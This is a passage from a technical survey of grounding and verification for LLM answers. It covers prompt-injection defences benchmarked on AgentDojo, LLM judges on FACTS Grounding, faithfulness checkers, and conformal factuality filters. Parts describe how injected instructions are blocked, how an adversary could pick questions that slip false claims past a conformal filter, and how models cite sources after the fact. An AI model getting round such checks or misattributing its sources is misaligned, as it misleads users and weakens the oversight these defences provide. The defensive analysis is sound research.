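They also compared four setups on AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks completed by the three models on which PACT did best, and how many of 27 attack goals each setup blocked.

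| Defence | Qwen-max | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o-mini | Attack goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 59.8% | 24 to 26 |
| FIDES | 50.5% | 48.5% | 55.7% | 24 to 26 |
| CaMeL | 29.9% | 28.9% | 30.9% | 27 |
| PACT | 38.1% | 42.3% | 46.4% | 27 |

PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL and also blocked every attack. However, CaMeL and PACT blocked only one to three more attacks than no defence. By the clean-run bound, blocking all 27 attacks is compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 10.5%. The argument for either design therefore rests more on how it works than on these counts.

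The comparison with FIDES is doubtful. Fan and colleagues describe FIDES and CaMeL as systems that allow or block a tool call as a whole. But Costa and colleagues say FIDES can require a trusted recipient and still allow an untrusted message, and CaMeL's policies can also check each argument's labels. FIDES with policy checks blocked every real attack in Microsoft's tests, so its poor results here are probably due to the policies Fan and colleagues used.

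PACT's guarantee holds only if its contracts and labels are correct. Fan and colleagues generated both automatically, and on 20 real tools the software assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins correctly. A label that gives data too little trust blocks legitimate work, and one that gives it too much can let an attack through.

### Policies and approvals

Someone has to write policies that specify which sources to trust, who may read each document and what each tool may do with untrusted data. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that writing and maintaining these policies burdens users. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through.

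CaMeL's policies are Python functions that look at one tool call and allow or deny it, so they can't enforce some rules that depend on the whole plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. The agent breaks this rule if it does neither for some ticket, and no check of a single call can detect that omission. CaMeLoT translates the whole plan into a model of its possible steps and checks the rule before any tool runs. If the plan fails, the planning model gets an example of the failure and can try again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

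When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user for approval, as the Greek assistant does for every action with side effects. Too many requests teach people to click "yes" without reading. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that labels reduce this problem, and that the usual comparisons miss this benefit. Those comparisons count only the tasks that a protected agent completes without asking the user, but they let an unprotected agent act freely. In practice, many products ask for approval before consequential actions.

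Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without needing human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that required approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%. FIDES, which requires approval only when an action fails a policy check, completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model is given the policies, completed 59.1%.

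Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions, but then has to notice any planted instruction among the tasks.

### When a trusted value is wrong

Labels record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. If Bob has changed jobs but the company directory still lists his old address, that address has a trusted label and the email goes to the wrong place. Kolluri and colleagues note that label checks also don't catch a model's own mistakes, such as misreading the user's request.

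Peters-Gill and colleagues found errors of this kind in a second test, on industrial equipment. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The coordinating agent had already written its program, so it carried on with the wrong data.

Conversely, a result can be right but rest on a source that should not have counted. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) is about decisions in organizations, where an agent might approve a request based on an expired waiver that happens to agree with the current policy. The decision is correct, but an auditor couldn't accept the reason for it. If the policy later changes, nothing in the record shows that the decision needs another look.

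Salas's system, Matrix, records which policies and facts each decision depends on. He compared it with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation in five invented scenarios that included drafts and expired waivers as distractions. Both approaches chose the expected action every time but differed in whether they cited documents that had no authority. In another test, a policy changed after the work was done. Matrix repeated 3 tasks, while a full rerun repeated 18, and both ended with up-to-date results.

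These tests are small, and Salas wrote the scenarios himself. A language model still judges which documents apply, so Matrix can accurately record a wrong judgment. Salas also reports that one of his rules failed. It was meant to block a decision unless the case file contained every required type of authority, but on the first set of artificial case files from outside the setting in which he wrote it, the rule blocked the complete files as well as the incomplete ones.

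## Judging whether an answer is supported: the FACTS Grounding benchmark

A label can show which document a sentence came from, but not whether the document supports it. For example, a model can read the right lease and still misstate it. No exact test can catch such mistakes because the same fact can be worded in many ways, so software has to rely on a checker that is sometimes wrong. FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark from Google, measures how often its checkers are wrong by comparing them with human ratings.

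### Splitting, comparing and combining

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant, "Your rent is $1,200. It is due on the first of the month, and you can keep a cat." The lease gives the same rent and due date but bans pets. A typical checker works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. "It is due on the first of the month" becomes "The rent is due on the first of the month."
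2. An entailment model or an LLM judge compares each claim with the lease. Developers train an entailment model on pairs of texts to predict whether the first supports the second, and it returns a score between 0 and 1.
3. Software combines the results. If the three claims score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.03, the average is 0.66. But a rule that every claim must have support depends on the lowest score, so this answer fails.

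Each step can introduce errors. The first model might shorten "You can keep a cat if the landlord agrees" to "You can keep a cat", which the lease doesn't support. In the second step, many specialized checkers can read only short texts, as *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Such a checker might reject a correct total for the year's rent because the monthly rent and the length of the lease are on different pages.

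In the third step, small errors on individual claims compound across an answer. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will flag 26% of fully supported answers that contain 15 claims.

### How FACTS Grounding scores an answer

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts. Google published 860 of them and keeps the other 859 private so that developers can't train models on those. Each prompt contains a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. One request, for example, is for a summary of a French hospital's study of pregnancy after 40. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, and average 2,500 tokens, with some as long as 32,000.

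The prompt writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the borderline cases that made Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test a matter of judgment.

LLM judges then check each answer. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for the judges. The prompt that worked best for two of the three original judges requires the judge to label every sentence of the answer and quote the evidence.

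| Sentence in the answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Apples are red. | Supported |
| Bananas are green. | Contradictory |
| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | Unsupported |
| Enjoy your fruit! | Needs no support |

An answer passes only if every sentence is supported or needs no support, so either of the two middle sentences alone would make this answer fail. A model's score is the share of its answers that pass, averaged over the judges.

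The FACTS prompt tells the judge to be strict and to use outside knowledge only when it is trivial. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which examines how rewording a prompt affects LLM judges, includes a prompt that instead accepts "reasonable inference" and rates groundedness from 1 to 5. An answer rated 4, or "mostly grounded", would break the FACTS rule.

The documents come from the web, so a model may have seen some of them in training and may answer partly from memory. The judges check only whether the document supports the answer, not whether the model used the document.

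### Keeping vague answers from winning

A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded but doesn't explain the fall. The judges therefore also check whether each answer adequately addresses the request, and fail any that don't.

In the first version of the benchmark, this rule lowered the nine tested models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. It also moved Gemini 2.0 Flash into first place, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which lost more points.

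The check probably misses most vague answers. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 answers, and the published error rates imply that 150 belonged to one class and 300 to the other. If the 150 were the inadequate answers, which seems likely because few answers were disqualified, GPT-4o caught only 29 of them. The first version disqualified an answer only if all three judges, including GPT-4o, rejected it, so the panel could not have caught more than those 29. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding.

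A model can also keep the rule without being helpful by copying its source. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that a model that repeats the whole article instead of summarizing it makes no unsupported claims.

### The judges against human ratings

In the original tests, the judge's error rates depended heavily on its prompt. When Jacovi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single verdict on each answer, it missed 94% of the ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the grounded ones. With the sentence-by-sentence prompt, it missed 32% and wrongly flagged 17%. A prompt that added a second check reduced the misses to 18% but raised the false alarms to 39%.

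*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark in December 2025. It gives models the same prompts but uses a revised judge prompt and two new judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers chose them by testing many combinations on 320 answers that people had rated. The counts below come from the published percentages, which imply that people rated 252 answers as grounded and 68 as ungrounded.

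| Judge | Judge prompt | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly flagged (of 252) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | New | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Old | 23 | 19 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | Old | 19 | 18 | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | Old | 20 | 29 | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Old | 19 | 54 | 67.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Old | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
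| A program that approves everything | None | 0 | 0 | 78.8% |

Simple agreement is a weak measure here because most of the answers were grounded, so a program that approved every answer would have scored higher than both of the chosen judges. Cheng and colleagues instead used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers, giving the two classes equal weight. The F1 for each class combines the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right with the share of the class that the judge finds. For ungrounded answers, GPT-5's F1 is 2 × 46 / (115 + 68), or 50.3%, where 115 is the number of answers it flagged. Its F1 for grounded answers is 80.1%, so its macro-F1 is 65.2%.

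By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt scored 64.9%. With only 68 ungrounded answers, differences this small mean little. GPT-5's catch rate of 68%, for example, has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The older judges also missed a much larger share of ungrounded answers than in the original tests. GPT-4o's miss rate rose from 32% to 71% (48 of 68), and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 56% to 85%. The two tests used different answers, and the mistakes in the later set may have been harder to spot. A judge's error rate on one set of answers does not reliably predict its error rate on another.

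### When violations are rare

About 21% of the answers in the test were ungrounded, and 40% of the answers GPT-5 flagged as ungrounded actually were. The share of correct flags would be much lower for a chatbot that rarely gives ungrounded answers.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 2% are ungrounded, and GPT-5 checks them with the same error rates as in the test. It catches 68% of the 200 ungrounded answers, or about 135. It also flags 27% of the 9,800 grounded answers, or about 2,683. The share of flags that are right is:

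(0.02 × 0.676) / (0.02 × 0.676 + 0.98 × 0.274) ≈ 0.048

Only about 5% of the flags are right. If the company withheld every flagged answer, the share of ungrounded answers users see would fall from 2% to 0.9%, but they would lose 28% of all answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash would do little better, with about 6% of its flags right.

Even after a second check, most of the flagged answers would be false alarms. If the company sent the flagged answers to another judge with the same error rates and independent errors, about 11% of the answers flagged twice would be ungrounded. Real judges share some mistakes, so the true figure would probably be lower.

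False alarms do less harm if a flag only makes the chatbot write a new draft or show the source next to the answer. They also matter less in a benchmark that ranks models, as long as the judges make similar errors on every model's answers.

### Same prompts, different judges

Jacovi and colleagues found that the benchmark's original judges rated their own models' answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, which is why the benchmark uses more than one judge. The judges also differed in strictness. On the public prompts, before any disqualifications, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 88.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, while GPT-4o passed 72.7% of them.

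Scores fell when the judges changed. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a list of developers' self-reported results, gives 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% with the new judges. The preview may have differed slightly from the released model, but the change of judges probably accounts for most of the drop.

The 320 rated answers support this explanation. People accepted 79% of them, while the three original judges with the old prompt accepted 86% on average and the two new judges with the new prompt accepted 70%. The first version therefore probably overstated how often models stay grounded, and the second probably understates it.

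The new judges' errors also limit how high a model can score. If the judges had the same error rates on the benchmark as on the 320 answers, a model with only grounded answers would score about 78%, because GPT-5 would pass 73% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash 83%. A model with no grounded answers would still score about 42%. OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2%, so either the judges' error rates differ between models, or many of o3's answers failed for not addressing the request.

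### Better models with lower grounding scores

The 2025 version made grounding one of four tests. The others cover knowledge from memory, web search and questions about images. The table shows the percentages Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025 for five of the 15 models.

| Model | Average of four tests | Grounding | Memory | Web search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
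| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, well ahead of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored five points lower than 2.5 Pro on grounding. *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of these results, highlights that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors in web search and 35% fewer from memory. The drop in grounding appears only in the table of results.

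The contrast between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is greater. o3 answered almost twice as many questions correctly from memory, but its grounding score was about half as high. Some of o3's grounding failures may come from adding true details that aren't in the document, but the published scores don't show how many.

The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, had the second and third highest grounding scores. If they favoured their own answers by about 3%, as the original judges did, that bias would be enough to change their order relative to Gemini 3 Pro, but not to explain their lead over most other models.

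Results from March 2026 show a similar split. According to a newsletter by Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 led on grounding with 76.17%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on web search and memory. By the rough calculation above, GPT-5.2's score is close to the highest the judges would give a perfectly grounded model, so further progress may be hard to measure without better judges.

A single score can hide such differences. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on Thomson Reuters' own models, gives each model a single factuality score: 71.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, 68.3 for GPT-5.4 and 59.8 for Claude Sonnet 5. These scores don't show which model stays closest to its sources.

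*DataTrace* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find the root cause of a fault in data. It scores each agent twice, once for correct answers and once for correct answers that rest on the right evidence. Of eight open models, Qwen2.5-14B had the largest gap between the two scores, seven percentage points. In about 9 of its 128 cases, it named the right cause without adequate evidence.

### How far people agree

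Human ratings also contain errors. Under the FACTS rule, an answer fails if it has one unsupported sentence, but a person reading a long, mostly accurate summary may let one pass. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested for this in *Averaging Bias*, using four collections of summaries that people had rated as faithful or unfaithful to their source.

The collections have one rating per summary, so the researchers had five open models judge each sentence separately. They then combined these verdicts using both the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence is unsupported, and the mean, which is the share of supported sentences. If people apply the strict rule, their ratings should follow the minimum more closely than the mean.

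In two of the collections, human ratings correlated more strongly with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges. For the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlation on HaluEval was 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. In the other two collections, the mean had the stronger correlation for three of the five judges.

Errors by the judges could create the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum completely but the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many errors their method could tolerate and had a person check 492 sentences. Every judge made fewer errors than this limit, although the worst was wrong on 29% of the sentences from one collection.

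They also looked for summaries that people had rated as faithful but in which all five judges flagged at least one sentence. A reviewer then checked the sentences that all five had flagged in up to 25 of these summaries per collection.

| Collection | Faithful-rated summaries with a flagged sentence | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
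| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Overall, the reviewer confirmed 61 of 78 flags (78%). Some of the confirmed errors, especially in HaluEval, were website text that had leaked into the summaries, which raters may have ignored as irrelevant. But others were invented details or mixed-up names, so at least some raters were not applying the strict rule.

The same thing may have happened with the 320 answers in the FACTS test, in which case some of GPT-5's 69 apparent false alarms were correct. If 25 of them were, GPT-5 caught 71 of 93 ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged 44 of 227 grounded ones. With 2% of answers ungrounded, about 7% of its flags would then be right instead of 5%.

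People also disagree about what counts as a violation. FaithBench, a collection of 750 summaries by ten models, has separate labels for "benign" additions, which are true but not in the article, and "questionable" cases. Tamber and colleagues report that raters agreed least on these two labels, which apply to 151 of the summaries (20%). Under a strict grounding rule, the benign additions are violations, like the remark about Merck in the vaccine summary.

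### Smaller checkers and FaithJudge

Entailment models are much smaller than the LLMs that serve as judges, so running them on every answer takes less compute. Because they return a score, developers can choose a threshold to balance misses against false alarms, and can use conformal methods to set one that meets a stated error rate.

Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Vectara, compared several of them with LLM judges on four collections of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed, so random guessing scores 50%. HHEM is Vectara's model, and MiniCheck was trained on false claims generated by GPT-4.

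| Checker | Average of four collections | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, 110 million parameters, claim by claim | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters, whole summary | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o with the FACTS prompt | 76.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini with the FACTS prompt | 75.0% | 68.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck came within about three points of GPT-4o on average. The figures for FaithBench are low partly because it uses articles chosen because existing checkers disagreed on them.

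Splitting summaries into claims raised the average for four of the seven specialized models, including HHEM, but lowered it for Bespoke-MiniCheck. GPT-4o also did worse with a list of claims (73.0%) than with the FACTS prompt, which has it read the whole summary and label each sentence.

Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, shows an LLM judge nine summaries of the same article by other models, with the errors that people marked in each, before the judge checks a new summary. On FaithBench, these examples raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%. With them, the judge caught 322 of the 396 summaries that had unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones.

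These figures leave out the benign and questionable cases. FaithJudge flagged only 34 of the 84 summaries with benign additions. If benign additions count as violations, its catch rate drops from 81% to 74%. Most of its flags would also still be wrong when violations are rare. If 2% of summaries were ungrounded, about 11% of its flags would be right. That is roughly twice the share for GPT-5 on the FACTS test, although the two tests used different texts.

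FaithJudge relies on human annotations of other summaries of the same article, and it catches fewer errors when it has fewer annotated examples. It therefore suits ranking new models on a fixed set of articles, where people need to mark the errors only once. It can't be used this way to check a chatbot's answer to a tenant's question about her own lease, because nobody has annotated nine other summaries of that lease.

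## Promising a maximum error rate: conformal factuality

Even if its checker makes mistakes, a company can promise that, on average, at most a chosen percentage of answers, such as 10% or 20%, will contain a wrong claim. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for making such promises about the output of any model. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts it to text as conformal factuality. Software scores the claims in an answer and deletes those that score below a threshold, which is set using a sample of labelled answers.

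### From labelled answers to a threshold

The method works as follows:

1. The company collects a chatbot's answers to n questions, called the calibration set. A language model splits each answer into claims, and people label every claim as correct or wrong.
2. Software gives each claim a score for how reliable it seems.
3. For each answer, software finds the lowest threshold that leaves only correct claims when it deletes everything at or below that threshold. This is the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim.
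4. Software sorts the n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the maximum error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In every new answer, software deletes the claims that score at or below the chosen threshold. A language model turns the remaining claims back into ordinary text.

"Wrong" can mean false or unsupported by a given document, depending on the instructions to the people who label the claims. Suppose one calibration answer is about a lease:

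| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The rent is $1,200. | 0.90 | Correct |
| It is due on the first of the month. | 0.80 | Correct |
| The tenant can keep a cat. | 0.55 | Wrong |
| The deposit is one month's rent. | 0.35 | Correct |

The threshold for this answer is 0.55. It removes the claim about the cat, but also the correct claim about the deposit, which has an even lower score.

Suppose the calibration set has nine answers, with thresholds of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the company chooses α = 0.2. The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth threshold is 0.70. From then on, the chatbot deletes every claim that scores 0.70 or less. (Mohri and Hashimoto's version keeps a claim that scores exactly 0.70, which matters only when scores are tied.)

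### Why the guarantee holds

A new answer also has its own threshold, but nobody knows it because the claims haven't been labelled. The filter removes every wrong claim if this threshold is 0.70 or lower, and otherwise lets at least one through.

The proof assumes that the nine old questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have arrived in any order. The new answer's threshold is then equally likely to be the lowest of the ten, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. It is no higher than 0.70 if it is among the lowest eight, which has a probability of 8/10. In general:

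P(the filtered answer contains no wrong claim) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee does not depend on how good the scores are. Even random scores would give the same guarantee, but the filter would have to delete many more correct claims.

The size of the calibration set limits what a company can promise. With nine answers and α = 0.05, the position would be ⌈10 × 0.95⌉ = 10, but there are only nine thresholds, so the filter has to delete everything. A 95% promise needs at least 19 labelled answers, and a 99.9% promise needs at least 999.

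The probability also averages over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but in practice the company draws one set and keeps the resulting threshold. If the scores have no ties, a threshold set from nine answers has a 44% chance of giving a true success rate below 80%, and a 7% chance of giving one below 60%. With 1,000 calibration answers, the true rate would usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%.

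### Half of each biography

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three public collections. They labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many of those answers supported the claim. The table gives approximate results.

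| Task | Answers with no wrong claim, before | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | 50% |
| Questions from Google searches | 75% | 90% | 25% |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | 10% |

In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter kept his career at *The Globe and Mail* and his books but deleted his date of birth and a false claim about award nominations. It deleted everything from the biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the chatbot advised the user to try a search engine.

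The guarantee assumes that the language model neither adds nor drops a claim when it turns the surviving claims back into text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that the rewriting model may invent new claims, and proposes calibrating how the original model samples its answers instead of editing them afterwards.

Deleting a claim also causes problems when the remaining claims depend on it. A filter might delete two equations from a maths solution and keep the line "Setting these equal gives p = 8". The line may be correct, but a reader can't follow it without the equations. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore evaluates each step together with the steps it depends on.

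### An average over all questions

A promise of 80% applies to the average across all questions, so the rate for some kinds of question can be lower. Suppose nine in ten users ask about famous people and one in ten asks about obscure ones. If 85% of the filtered answers about famous people are free of wrong claims, but only 35% of those about obscure people are, the average is still 80%.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this pattern in 8,516 biographies by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They grouped the subjects by how often their Wikipedia pages were viewed in one month. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with popularity and exceeded the promised maximum for people whose pages were rarely viewed. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) likewise point out that one threshold is too lenient for hard questions and too strict for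 easy ones.

Cherian and colleagues address this problem by letting the threshold depend on features of the question, so that the guarantee holds separately for each group that the developers define in advance. In their test, the filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. To keep enough text, they had to allow up to three false claims per biography.

This remedy needs far more labels. The least-viewed group made up only 1.5% of the biographies, or about 90 of the 5,890 in the calibration set, so Cherian and colleagues used a language model to label the claims. The guarantee can still fail for a group that nobody defined, such as obscure people who share a name with a famous one. A guarantee for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

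### When the questions or the model change

New questions must also resemble the calibration set. A chatbot calibrated on questions about leases may get questions about mortgages next year, or its developer may replace the underlying model.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of calibrating on a different model's answers. It filtered answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, calibrating once on 50 of that model's own answers and once on the labelled examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4. With GPT-4's examples, the share of answers without a wrong claim could fall below the target, especially on maths problems. Some scoring methods kept the share above the target, but only by deleting many more correct claims.

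Chen and colleagues also replaced some correct claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The success rate dropped sharply below the target because the scores did not separate the new claims from correct ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the rate back up, but it also raised the threshold so far that many more answers were left empty. To use this fix, a company would also have to know how many false claims to expect.

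Retrieval can also break the exchangeability assumption. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used conformal prediction to select passages that probably came from the right source. This improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets, but the guarantee did not hold in general because exchangeability depends on how the retriever is set up.

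Some newer methods allow for a changing mix of questions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far the actual error rate can stray from the target as the mix changes, and this limit shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. These methods address changes in what users ask, but new labels are still needed when a new model makes different mistakes on the same questions.

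Adjusting the threshold after each observed error also has limits. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested this on systems that release or withhold whole outputs. When the data changed gradually, adjustment reduced the share of missed targets from 60% to 4%. But when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another where the model's error rate exceeded the target, 14 of 16 tests missed the target with or without adjustment. A separate monitor, given the correct answer to every question, certified none of the 16.

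### Errors in the labels

The guarantee concerns claims that the labellers would call wrong, so their mistakes affect it. In the example with nine answers, suppose a labeller wrongly rejects a correct claim that scored 0.95 in the answer whose threshold was 0.10. That answer's threshold becomes 0.95, and the chatbot's threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Suppose instead the labeller overlooks the wrong claim that scored 0.70, and the next-highest-scoring wrong claim in that answer scored 0.15. The chatbot's threshold then falls to 0.55, and more wrong claims get through.

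Random mistakes in the calibration labels mostly push the threshold up. In a test on image descriptions, *IntroConformal* (2026) flipped up to 15% of these labels at random. The error rate stayed within its limit, but the share of withheld outputs rose from 25% to 77%. *SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern when it calibrated LLM judges that choose the better of two answers. With 20% of the labels flipped, many of the judges gave almost no verdicts.

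Systematic labelling mistakes are more dangerous. If labellers tend to accept one kind of false claim, such as a plausible date, the threshold may be too low and the calibration data won't show it. This is a particular risk when LLM judges do the labelling. In the RAG experiments below, the same model wrote the answers and labelled the claims, so it may have labelled its own mistakes as correct.

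### Empty answers satisfy the promise

Like any system that may abstain, a filter can meet its target by deleting everything, and experiments with RAG come close to this.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on questions that it researched over several rounds of searching. With a 95% target on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, 96.4% of the filtered answers counted as fully supported, but 90.3% of the filtered answers were empty. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested the newer GPT-6 Luna, which decided for itself when to search again. The table shows results for Natural Questions.

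| Target | GPT-4o mini: answers not empty | Of those, fully supported | GPT-6 Luna: answers not empty | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 51.4% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 17.2% | 89.1% |

For GPT-4o mini, raising the target from 80% to 95% removed most of the remaining answers and barely improved the reliability of the rest. At the 95% target, about 28% of the answers users received contained an unsupported claim. This estimate is rough because each test used 30 questions and only about three answers were left after filtering. For GPT-6 Luna, the share of answers that were fully supported rose from 65.3% without a filter to 89.1% at the strictest setting, but five in six questions got no answer.

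The scores probably explain much of this loss. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by multiplying its similarity in meaning to a retrieved passage by that passage's similarity to the search query. A false claim on the right topic can do well on both measures. For example, if a lease sets the rent at $1,200, "The rent is $1,500" is almost as similar to the lease as "The rent is $1,200".

Kotte's work gives a sense of how much better a filter could do. He considers a stricter promise, that at most a share α of the *released* answers are wrong, for systems that can only release or withhold whole answers. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and μ is greater than α, the system must withhold at least this share:

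(μ − α) / (1 − α)

About 34.7% of GPT-6 Luna's unfiltered answers had an unsupported claim. Reducing this rate to 5% among released answers by withholding whole answers would require withholding at least (0.347 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 31%, of all answers. A perfect score would reach this minimum by withholding only wrong answers. The actual filter removed every claim from 83% of the answers and still left errors in about 11% of the rest, even though it could delete single claims.

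Better scores are therefore one way to keep more text. Cherian and colleagues trained a combination of four scores on medical questions and kept 39% of claims at a 90% target, while the score that counts agreement among repeated answers kept 24%. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models matched or beat LLMs at scoring biographies, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

The other way is to promise a lower success rate, meaning a lower probability that the answer contains no false claims. Cherian and colleagues' system can choose this rate separately for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. When a user asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% promise required deleting almost the whole answer. The system instead kept nearly all of it and stated a 63% probability that it contained no false claim. Across the medical questions, the stated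 probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the actual success rates well. The user gets a readable answer and an accurate warning, but a 37% chance of a false claim is high for an answer about a vaccine.

A filter that keeps more claims may still delete the one the user asked for. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question. On maths problems and Google searches, filters often deleted that information from answers that had included it.

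### A rate compared with a rule

Under a 95% promise, a service that produces a million answers a day could release 50,000 answers a day that contain a wrong claim. A mask on citation labels blocks every invented label, however many answers the service produces. It needs no labelled examples and works equally well for questions about leases and mortgages.

Code can check a label but not the truth of a claim, so the most a system can guarantee about truth is a rate of correct answers. Raising that rate does not turn it into an invariant. As the permitted error rate α approaches zero, the required number of labelled answers grows without limit, and the threshold rises to the one needed for the worst answer in the calibration set. If the scores can be wrong about any claim, the only way to guarantee 100% is for the chatbot to make no claims.

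In a conformal filter, software enforces an exact rule that no claim scoring 0.70 or less reaches the rewriting step. The connection between the score and the truth is statistical, however, and it depends on users asking ordinary questions. Someone who wants the chatbot to say something false can search for questions on which wrong claims score above 0.70 and ask only those. These questions aren't exchangeable with the calibration set, so the promised error rate doesn't apply to them.

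## Whether the model used the source it cites: experiments with altered passages

Even a perfect check that a cited passage supports a claim can't show whether the model took the claim from that passage. A chatbot can write a fact it learned in training and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

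### Correct and faithful citations

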